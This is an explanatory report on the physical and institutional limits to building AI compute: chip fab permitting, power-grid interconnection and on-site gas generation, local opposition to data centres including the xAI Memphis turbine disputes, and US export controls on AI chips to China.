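For many years, air pollution and hazardous waste permits were the main ones that slowed American fabs. Clean Air Act permits can take 12 to 18 months for a large project, according to a 2017 White House report that VerWey cites. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. It became a problem for fabs when the CHIPS Act of 2022 offered them subsidies, as CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* had warned before the Act passed. Full NEPA impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took four and a half years on average, far longer than it takes to build a fab.

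In October 2024 the United States exempted some subsidised fabs from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). To qualify, a project had to start construction by the end of that year or receive federal grants worth less than 10% of its cost. The exemption mostly prevented a delay that the subsidies would have caused, so there is little reason to expect fabs to be built faster than they were before the subsidies. TSMC's first Arizona fab was late for other reasons, and was already about to enter production when the exemption passed.

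Companies still need air and water permits. Trinity Consultants' *Permitting the future* warns that they may also need NEPA review again, depending on the site, who owns the land and future rules. Trinity sells advice on permits, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulties.

Flexible air permits are a different kind of reform with a clearer record. Intel's permit for a fab in Oregon let it change equipment without a new review as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed level. According to VerWey, Intel made 150 to 200 changes under the permit and saved hundreds of business days. This flexibility helps a company get more out of an existing fab, which is usually quicker than building another.

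### Investment caution

A company that decides to build a fab in 2026 has to guess what chips will sell for in 2030. Memory makers have often guessed wrong. Their products are nearly interchangeable, and their factories cost almost as much to run half empty as full, so a small surplus can make prices collapse. If 10% more memory halved the price, the industry's revenue would fall by 45%. In 2023, after one such glut, Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won, or about $11 billion. By contrast, Samsung as a whole made an operating profit of 107 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026.

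TSMC has been cautious as well. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but Wei told analysts that he discounts his customers' forecasts. He believes each customer is honest, yet "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC also checks on the progress of data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

The caution is an institutional limit, because a board could drop it at its next meeting, but the resulting shortage is a capacity limit. TSMC, for example, traditionally stopped adding capacity to a generation of chips once it reached its target, but in 2026 it abandoned that practice for 3 nm. It expects the three extra fabs to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027, and in Japan in 2028. Meanwhile, it is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers.

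It is also hard to tell caution from a preference for high prices. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and Wei joked in July that he was jealous of one memory maker's 86% gross margin. A firm that earns that much from scarcity may be slow to end it even if it doesn't fear a glut.

Long-term contracts should reduce the fear, since they move some of the risk to the buyer. AI and cloud companies have signed agreements, typically for three to five years, that cover up to 70% of the big memory makers' capacity (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). But a new fab takes about that long to build and bring to full output, so a memory maker that started building on the day it signed a three-year agreement would have little to sell from the fab before the agreement ended.

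## Electricity for data centres

The "power bottleneck" that held back AI companies in the United States in 2025 consists of shortages of power stations, electrical equipment, long-distance lines and grid connections. These shortages have different causes, and having more of one resource rarely makes up for a lack of another. Many developers now plan to avoid the grid and generate their own electricity, mostly from gas.

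### Four shortages

A grid needs enough power stations to meet demand in its busiest hour, so planners count only the output they can rely on at such times. For a solar farm on a winter evening, that is close to zero. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the United States is adding barely 15 GW of reliable capacity a year and will add 20 GW or more a year by 2030. Data centres have to share this new capacity with factories, homes and electric cars.

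The equipment in short supply includes turbines, transformers (which change the voltage) and breakers (which cut off a faulty line). Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, another SemiAnalysis study, that several big manufacturers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, have sold their main products three to four years ahead. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one type of insulated connector that a large transformer needs before it can leave the factory.

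Long-distance lines carry power from regions with a surplus to regions without one. Construction takes a few years, but the developer may first need consent from several states and hundreds of landowners, and an agreement on who pays. Permitting for the SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona took about 17 years.

Interconnection is a utility's study and approval of a new grid connection, plus any construction the connection requires. *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, notes that some AI data centres face years of delay even where power is available. Federal reforms in 2023 dealt with connections for power stations but not for large customers.

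| Shortage | Kind of limit | What would remain if the rules changed tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | Capacity | Years of building, unless new customers can avoid the peak hours |
| Equipment | Capacity | Order books of three to four years at several big makers |
| Long-distance lines | Institutional, then capacity | A few years of construction |
| Interconnection | Institutional, then capacity | New substations, transformers and local lines |

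### How a connection request works

Procedures differ between utilities, but a large data centre typically goes through five steps:

1. The developer applies to the local utility, giving the site, the maximum demand and the date it needs the power. It usually pays a fee and shows that it controls the land.
2. Engineers simulate the grid with the new customer on it. They check whether any line or transformer would overload at peak demand, even if another line or a power station failed.
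3. If something would overload, they design and price the upgrades.
4. The developer signs a contract and puts up a financial guarantee, so that other customers don't have to pay for a substation nobody uses.
5. The utility orders the equipment, builds the connection and raises the supply in stages.

For customers of 200 MW or more, all this typically takes at least five years, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Power stations have their own queue, so a data centre can be waiting for a power station that is still in it. The median wait for power stations rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023 (Gillett 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). Among US power projects that opened in 2025, the median had reached five years (Osmonbekov 2026, *AI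 wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

Speculative requests make the queue longer. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of that as phantom demand. Developers often apply in several places for a single campus, or apply before they have a customer. Engineers still have to study these requests, and if a developer withdraws, they may have to repeat the studies of projects later in the queue. Texas has since introduced a minimum study fee of $100,000 and required developers to show that they control the site, and speculative applications have slowed.

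Faster studies would shorten only part of the wait. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and breakers will not arrive sooner. If a utility finished its studies in a year and only then ordered from a maker with a three-year backlog, the customer would still wait at least four years. Large technology companies avoid this delay by ordering transformers before they finish planning the building, but smaller developers often cannot afford to.

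### Spare capacity outside the peak

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and that its only difficulty is delivering it. In SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the grid's spare capacity is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. Both can be right, because the SemiAnalysis figure describes the busiest hours of the year and the grid has plenty of spare capacity at most other times.

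Demand peaks on a few very hot afternoons and very cold mornings. Utilities have to own or contract enough capacity for those hours, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that average demand on US grids is only about 53% of the peak. It also examines how much new demand the existing system could serve if new customers accepted brief cuts.

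The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. It assumed that each area could always supply as much as its highest demand in that season, summer or winter. It then added a constant new load to every hour and, whenever the total exceeded the seasonal peak, cut the new load by the excess. It raised the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity the load would otherwise have used in a year.

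| Share of yearly use given up | Equivalent hours at zero power | New load the grid could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

The cuts lasted about two hours on average, and in nearly 90% of the affected hours the new customers kept at least half their power. A data centre could get through such cuts by using batteries or backup generators, or by pausing a training run. Even the lowest figure, 76 GW, equals about five years of new firm capacity at the present rate of 15 GW a year. This is probably the largest change that a rule or contract could make to US power supply.

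Utilities' most serious objection to the Duke estimate is that it leaves out the limits of the lines within each area. A region may have 10 GW to spare while the only line to a particular site is full. Utilities also point out that some of the idle capacity is unavailable because they service their plants in spring and autumn, when demand is low. They add that a cold spell can last for days, longer than most batteries can supply power.

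Grid operators also need to be sure that a customer will cut its demand when told to, and won't do so without warning. In July 2024 a line fault in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data centres to switch to backup power almost at once, which left the grid with a sudden surplus. Contracts, meters and remote switches can deal with much of this, but fixing the problem of local lines requires construction. The 76 GW is therefore better read as the demand that existing power stations could supply than as the demand that data centres could connect to the grid.

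Utilities also have a financial interest in building more, since regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build. But some already offer connections that they can interrupt when the grid is strained. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consultancy Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that new customers may have to accept such terms or wait years for full service.

### Waiting for the grid or burning gas

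If a developer applies for power for a 1 GW campus at the end of 2026 and the grid connection takes five years, the campus opens at the end of 2031. On-site generators might be ready in two years if the developer uses small turbines, engines or fuel cells and a gas pipeline runs nearby. The following comparison of the two options uses round, assumed figures.

| | Grid | On-site gas |
|---|---|---|
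| Opening | End of 2031 | End of 2028 |
| Generators to buy | None | 1.3 GW, including spares, for $3.25 billion |
| Yearly cost of electricity | $610 million | $830 million |
| Scarce equipment | Large transformers, breakers | Generators, pipeline capacity |

The grid price is $70 per megawatt-hour. The on-site cost consists of about $430 million to repay the generators over 15 years at 10% interest, $300 million for gas at $4 per million British thermal units, and $100 million for maintenance. The campus needs the spare units because it has no grid power as backup.

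On-site power costs $220 million a year more than grid power, a difference of over a third. But Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion, so the campus has to earn $10 billion a year to pay for itself in five years. The extra power cost is about 2% of that, a small price for opening three years earlier. If gas doubled in price, the extra cost would rise to about 5% of the required earnings.

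The two-year schedule is much less certain than the cost. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a large campus in New Mexico with its own gas turbines. The application for one of its two power plants listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase". After the turbines ran into trouble over air permits, Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these still needed a new pipeline to supply them. The state refused a route across its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029. If they are right, the project will have saved little or no time over an ordinary five-year wait for the grid.

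### Forecasts of growth and on-site power

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data centres to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They expect on-site generation to power well over half of new data centres from 2028, and annual sales of equipment for it to pass 50 GW by 2029. If the grid gains about 20 GW of firm capacity in 2030, about 64 GW of the 84 GW added that year will have to come from elsewhere, even if data centres take all the new grid capacity.

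SemiAnalysis's forecast of 84 GW of new capacity in a single year looks high. Berkeley Lab, a federally funded research centre, projects that all US data centres together will use nearly 12% of the country's electricity by 2030, an average of roughly 60 GW. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, but this explains only a small part of the gap. TSMC's entire 3 nm output, at its mid-2026 rate, would also supply enough chips in a year for less than half of the 84 GW.

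SemiAnalysis has a better record on turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that the turbine shortage, which many observers had feared would limit on-site power, "proved far easier" to overcome than expected because buyers turned to other machines. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy had full order books, so buyers turned to large piston engines from Wärtsilä and Bergen, and to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. These manufacturers all use different factories from the big turbine makers.

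That is an important difference from lithography. A chipmaker that cannot get an EUV machine has only much poorer alternatives, while a data centre can run on electricity from almost any source. The big turbine makers are still booked years ahead, but this no longer limits data centres as much. Pipelines may be harder to replace, as the New Mexico campus shows.

### The dispute over delayed projects

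Several analysts reported in 2026 that much of this construction was running late. Sightline Climate, a data company, counted 140 US projects totalling at least 16 GW due by the end of the year, but only about 5 GW was under construction, according to TechSpot. It expected 30% to 50% to be delayed or cancelled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 GW planned worldwide for 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so most of that capacity was very unlikely to open on time. The investment bank Jefferies found that 12 GW of the 24 GW scheduled for 2026 was under construction, according to The Register.

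Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the conclusion that half the build-out is in trouble. They say Sightline's count leaves out many real sites, and that satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. The count also includes projects that were never likely to open in 2026. For example, one company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no physical progress. SemiAnalysis gives such projects much later dates or leaves them out. Over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

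Much of the disagreement about delays therefore comes from which projects are counted. Half of the projects developers announce can be late while nearly all of those on a more sceptically chosen list are on time. The definition of "late" also matters. A New Jersey developer promised its first 50 MW in four months and took ten or eleven, which was far behind its own schedule but still very fast for the industry.

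Some of the gap remains after these corrections. Jefferies found 12 GW under construction while SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW to open, and both can be right only if Jefferies missed many sites. SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors, and the stability of its forecasts doesn't prove they are accurate. Still, its method of checking each site is more convincing than counting press releases. The number of announced gigawatts is a poor guide to future compute, because a new or cancelled announcement may not change how much capacity is actually built.

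### Power for one training run

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), their joint white paper, puts the largest runs of 2025 at 100 to 150 MW. The forecast rests on this relation:

yearly growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

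Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year. The forecast assumed that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year and runs would lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. Dividing 4.2 by the larger pair of factors (1.52 × 1.2) gives annual growth in power demand of 2.3-fold, and dividing by the smaller pair (1.33 × 1.1) gives 2.9-fold. The bottom of the forecast range, 2.2-fold, continues the historical trend in power. The gap between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold annual growth compounds into a fourfold range by 2030. Power demand is pushed up by a limit on run length, because a model that trains for a year may be out of date when it is finished, so runs cannot keep getting much longer.

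They did not model whether anyone could supply this much power. 4 GW is modest for the country as a whole, about a fifth of what SemiAnalysis expected US data centres to add in 2026. Delivering it to one place is harder. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas, one of the largest projects under way, is designed for 1.2 GW. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, and EPRI reports that they have synchronised training across data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. This replaces one large connection request with several smaller ones, although sites that close together may still depend on the same power lines.

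### China's pace

China adds generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1%, or about 540 GW, from a year earlier. US developers added about 53 GW in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration.

These totals exaggerate China's lead a little, since solar and wind made up about 430 GW of the increase and planners can count on only part of that when demand peaks. But even without solar and wind, China added over 100 GW, about seven times the 15 GW of firm capacity that SemiAnalysis counts for the United States. Chinese data centres compete for this power with a much larger industrial sector, but a few gigawatts for AI are a small addition to such a system. Advanced chips are a far tighter limit on AI in China than power is, although more power makes it easier to use less efficient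 chips.

### Federal rules in December 2026

US states have historically controlled how large customers connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that FERC has authority over large connections to the interstate grid and told it to speed them up. Latitude Media reported that FERC declined in June 2026 to take over the connection process.

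The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or change them. The orders cover customers above 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts (Wilson and Li, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). One commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

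The largest of these operators, PJM, runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. In November, PJM proposed to study new customers and new power stations together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). FERC has been more receptive to voluntary flexibility. It approved an interruptible service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

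In December 2025, FERC also ordered PJM to create new terms for data centres beside power stations. The terms let these data centres pay for grid service based on what they actually draw from the grid, as the law firm BCLP explains. The order covers the kind of arrangement that Amazon and the utilities had fought over in Pennsylvania.

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026. It changes permitting under four environmental laws and widens federal authority over interstate transmission, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). It also directs regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate that these data centres could contribute about $55 billion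 to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under earlier policy. That is roughly the price of a single 1 GW AI campus, so the requirement is unlikely to deter many developers.

The Act has changed little so far because FERC still has to write many of the rules, as Camacho and Tamborrino (2026) explain in *Congress notched the permitting reform win*. Companies then have to build the lines, so most of the new transmission will probably arrive after 2030. Congress may also apply the charges to fewer data centres. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access or communications. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the environmental group Earthjustice, which opposes the amendment and fears it could also exempt cloud and AI services. The House was likely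 to vote on the amendment on 8 December.

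## Permission to build data centres

A company that has chips and a power supply still needs several permits before it can build a large data centre in the United States. The most basic is permission to use the land, which local councils can refuse, and many did in 2026. However, the company may respond to a refusal by moving the project to a neighbouring county.

### Who grants the permits

Local and state authorities grant most of the permits, including many that federal law requires. The times below are legal deadlines where the law sets one and rough guides elsewhere.

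| Permission | Who grants it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county council, after public hearings | Often 3–12 months; weeks if the zoning already allows data centres |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State or local air agency | A few months for small sources; 12–18 months for some large ones, despite a one-year deadline |
| Permit to discharge cooling water | Usually the state environmental agency | Application due 180 days before discharge starts |
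| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | US Army Corps of Engineers | About 45 days for minor losses; often a year or more for larger ones |
| Federal environmental review | Federal agency that funds the project, permits it or owns the land | Deadline of one year for a short assessment, two for a full statement |

Developers can apply for most of these at the same time, so the total wait is closer to the longest single wait than to the sum of them all. A project on private land with no federal money and no wetlands usually needs no federal review.

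Zoning carries the greatest risk of outright refusal. An air or water agency generally has to grant a permit to an applicant that meets its standards, but a council voting on a rezoning has much more freedom to say no.

### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first large data centre in less time than many of these permits take. Musk said in September 2024 that xAI had brought 100,000 H100 chips online in Memphis in 122 days. The company saved time by moving into a disused appliance factory and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough grid power.

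Turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre ran for about a year before the county granted an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a statement by lawyers who opposed the project, counts 35 turbines and calls them unlawful. The county health department relied on an exemption for turbines that stay less than 364 days. While the department was still considering the permit, local business leaders announced that the site had reached "full operational capacity", according to the Memphis Flyer. In July 2025 the department approved 15 permanent turbines.

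Opponents appealed, and in December 2025 the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reports that xAI's removal of the temporary turbines counted in the company's favour. The opponents' lawyers complained that the board had not considered the merits of their case. By then, a ruling against the temporary turbines could not have delayed the data centre.

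xAI repeated the method for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, but put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator told the company in July 2025 that they needed no permits, because they were on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The civil rights group NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 MW, without permits. A month earlier the state had approved a permit for 41. The NAACP (2026) says officials admitted setting the timetable for that permit around xAI's schedule.

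The judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit but let the department join the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable.

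The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day. Waiting could easily have cost more. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW US data centre about $550 million over its lifetime. Scaled to 495 MW, that is about $7.5 million a day. A fine alone would therefore not give a builder much reason to wait, but an order to shut down the turbines would.

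An air permit requirement limits a builder in a hurry only if someone enforces it before the turbines are running. In both states the regulator accepted xAI's reading of the rules, and the legal challenges took longer than the construction. Other builders, such as Oracle with its planned turbines in New Mexico, have had less luck or taken fewer risks.

### The growth of local opposition

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, has tracked opposition to US data centres since 2023. It counts the projects that local opponents have blocked or delayed and adds up their value. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives its 2025 total, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its second-quarter figures. The third-quarter figures come from another company, Relae, which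 counts only cancelled projects.

| Period | What the count includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but the value of blocked and delayed projects fell by almost half in the second quarter. Relae counted seven cancellations in the same season a year earlier.

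The dollar totals are a poor guide to how much computing power is at stake, because developers often announce the price of the buildings and electrical systems alone. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, which includes chips and servers, the $198 billion of projects disrupted in the first half of 2026 would come to about 4 GW. But chips and servers make up about 80% of that cost, so if every announced figure left them out, the total would be nearer 20 GW, about as much as SemiAnalysis expected US data centres to add in the whole year.

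Many of these projects may go ahead later. In Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, delays made up $46 billion of the total. Besides opposition, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) points to shortages of skilled labour and equipment.

### Moratoria, lawsuits and ballot measures

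Councils and states have increasingly refused all new data centres instead of judging each project separately. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction. Many acted before anyone had proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists a six-month pause in Harpersville, Alabama; an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico; and a pause through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas.

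New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more for up to a year, while the state studies their effects and writes common standards (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026)). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June with a 20 MW threshold. Maine's legislature had gone further in April by passing a freeze until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support (Brookings).

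Developers can challenge a refusal in court. In September 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a campus of more than 1 GW planned for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. A small local government may settle even if it has a good case, because it cannot afford to lose.

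Temporary moratoria are harder to overturn, at least when landowners claim that a pause has taken their property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. It added that pauses of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. New York's one-year order therefore looks fairly safe from such claims, while Independence County's five-year ban is more vulnerable.

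Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that 10 states held 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. Voters chose the restrictive side in 40 of them, according to Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026). The measures ranged from outright bans and caps on megawatts to votes on the zoning of a single site, and some were only advisory. The result exaggerates national hostility, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, but it still gives local politicians a strong reason to vote against data centres.

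Opposition has also reached state politics in Texas, one of the fastest places to build. In the summer, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of projects. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that his elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

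### Federal orders to speed up permits

The federal government, by contrast, has tried to speed up permits. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers data centres that need more than 100 MW and the power lines, pipelines and other equipment that serve them. It directs agencies to find more types of project that they can exempt from environmental review, and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger a review. Under the order, the Environmental Protection Agency is also to simplify its air and water rules, and several departments are to offer federal land. The order replaced one that President Biden had signed six months earlier, which also offered federal sites but attached conditions on clean power.

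In September 2025 the agency said it would let developers start work on the non-emitting parts of a project before getting an air permit. That could save months, because developers can put up the buildings while the agency considers the turbines.

Developers still need local zoning permission to build on private land. Of the 16 cancellations that Relae counted in the third quarter of 2026, seven followed formal denials by local governments, four followed zoning bans, and five were withdrawals by the developer (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Faster federal permits would probably have saved few of these projects. Building on federal land avoids much of the problem, but it requires enough power nearby.

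### Approval and construction times

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared how long large data centres in ten countries take to get from project approval to running chips. Their averages include projects that generate their own power.

| Country | Months from approval to running chips |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

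These estimates are rough, and the US figure mostly reflects places with favourable rules, such as Texas. They exclude the initial planning and land permits, so they don't measure how long permission takes. The estimates show that approved projects still need two years or more, and that the wait varies widely between countries that buy the same chips.

Construction accounts for only part of that wait. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had power for its 147 MW first phase in 13 months. If other developers could match that, something other than construction would account for nearly a year of the average American wait and well over two years of the average German wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mainly blame grid connections.

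If zoning adds 3 to 12 months to the American average, it accounts for between a ninth and a third of the total time. So for a project that wins approval, the wait for power usually matters more than the wait for permits.

### When refusals add up to a limit

A developer refused permission in one county can usually afford to try elsewhere. In the Carnegie model, a six-month delay costs a 100 MW data centre roughly 3% of its lifetime value. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026 would fit on 21 one-gigawatt campuses. Most counties could refuse permission without stopping a build-out of that size, provided the rest had enough power.

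Refusals of permission would start to limit AI if authorities blocked sites with power faster than developers could find others. Such sites are far scarcer than land, and opposition can spread from one place to the next. Superior, Wisconsin, paused new data centres after Google proposed one in a neighbouring town across the state line. Pauses would also have to be long, because a one-year moratorium does little to delay a project that has to wait five years for a grid connection, unless the authority keeps renewing it.

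Refusing permission for data centres would reduce total computing power only if chips were left with nowhere to run. As long as chips remain the main constraint, a refusal in Virginia changes where TSMC's chips are installed but not how many there are. It can still hurt a company that has chips on order and no other site ready.

A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and replacement sites abroad would take about two to three and a half years even after approval. Some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November 2026, but President Trump could veto it. Over a longer period, developers could move abroad. In the Carnegie model, an extra year of delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

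Most of these restrictions were meant to address the local effects of data centres, not the risks of AI. Data Center Watch's first report found that opponents mainly cared about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space. ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies, reports that New York gave similar reasons for its order. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control. A developer could answer many of these objections by paying for grid upgrades, using less water and building away from homes, and could then train any model it chose.

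## Export licences for AI chips

Companies need a US government licence to sell the most powerful American AI chips to China. This is the most clearly institutional of the limits on AI, because the chips exist, Chinese companies can pay for them, and the US government could allow the sales. Two administrations have repeatedly rewritten the rules, and the government undid three of its own controls in 2025 alone. Chinese developers have meanwhile obtained restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Since mid-2025, the Chinese government has also limited purchases of chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell.

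### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter finds the entry for its product (3A090 for AI chips, 4A090 for servers that contain them). It then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use, any of which can trigger a licence requirement. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

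Whether BIS grants a licence depends largely on the review policy it has set for that kind of sale. It nearly always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case" review officials weigh each one. BIS can therefore open or close a market by switching from one policy to the other, without changing the list.

The rules also cover chips that never pass through the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the "foreign direct product rule" puts them under US control because TSMC uses American technology. Smugglers risk up to 20 years in an American prison, but reselling a smuggled chip inside China is legal.

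### Total processing performance

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the central measure:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as two operations. Many chips perform twice as many operations per second at half the bit length, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs 1,979 trillion, which gives the same result.

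| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

By this measure the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has only 15% of the H100's processing power, but it reads its memory faster. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly to generate an answer, so the H20 can be better than the H100 at serving some models, though it is far worse at training them.

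### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Decision | Who decided | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top AI chips sold to China | Biden's Commerce Department | Chinese military use of AI and supercomputers |
| October 2023 | Wider technical limits | Biden's Commerce Department | Chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit the rules |
| January 2025 | Licences for sales almost worldwide | Biden's Commerce Department | Fear of chips reaching China through other countries |
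| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Trump administration | Concern about H20s in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | End of worldwide licensing | Trump's Commerce Department | Protests from industry and allies |
| July 2025 | Permission for H20 sales | Trump administration | Nvidia's lobbying and trade talks with China |
| December 2025 | Permission for H200 sales, for a 25% share | President Trump | Nvidia's lobbying |
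| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and five more countries | Treasury and National Security Council | Smuggling and rental through Southeast Asia |

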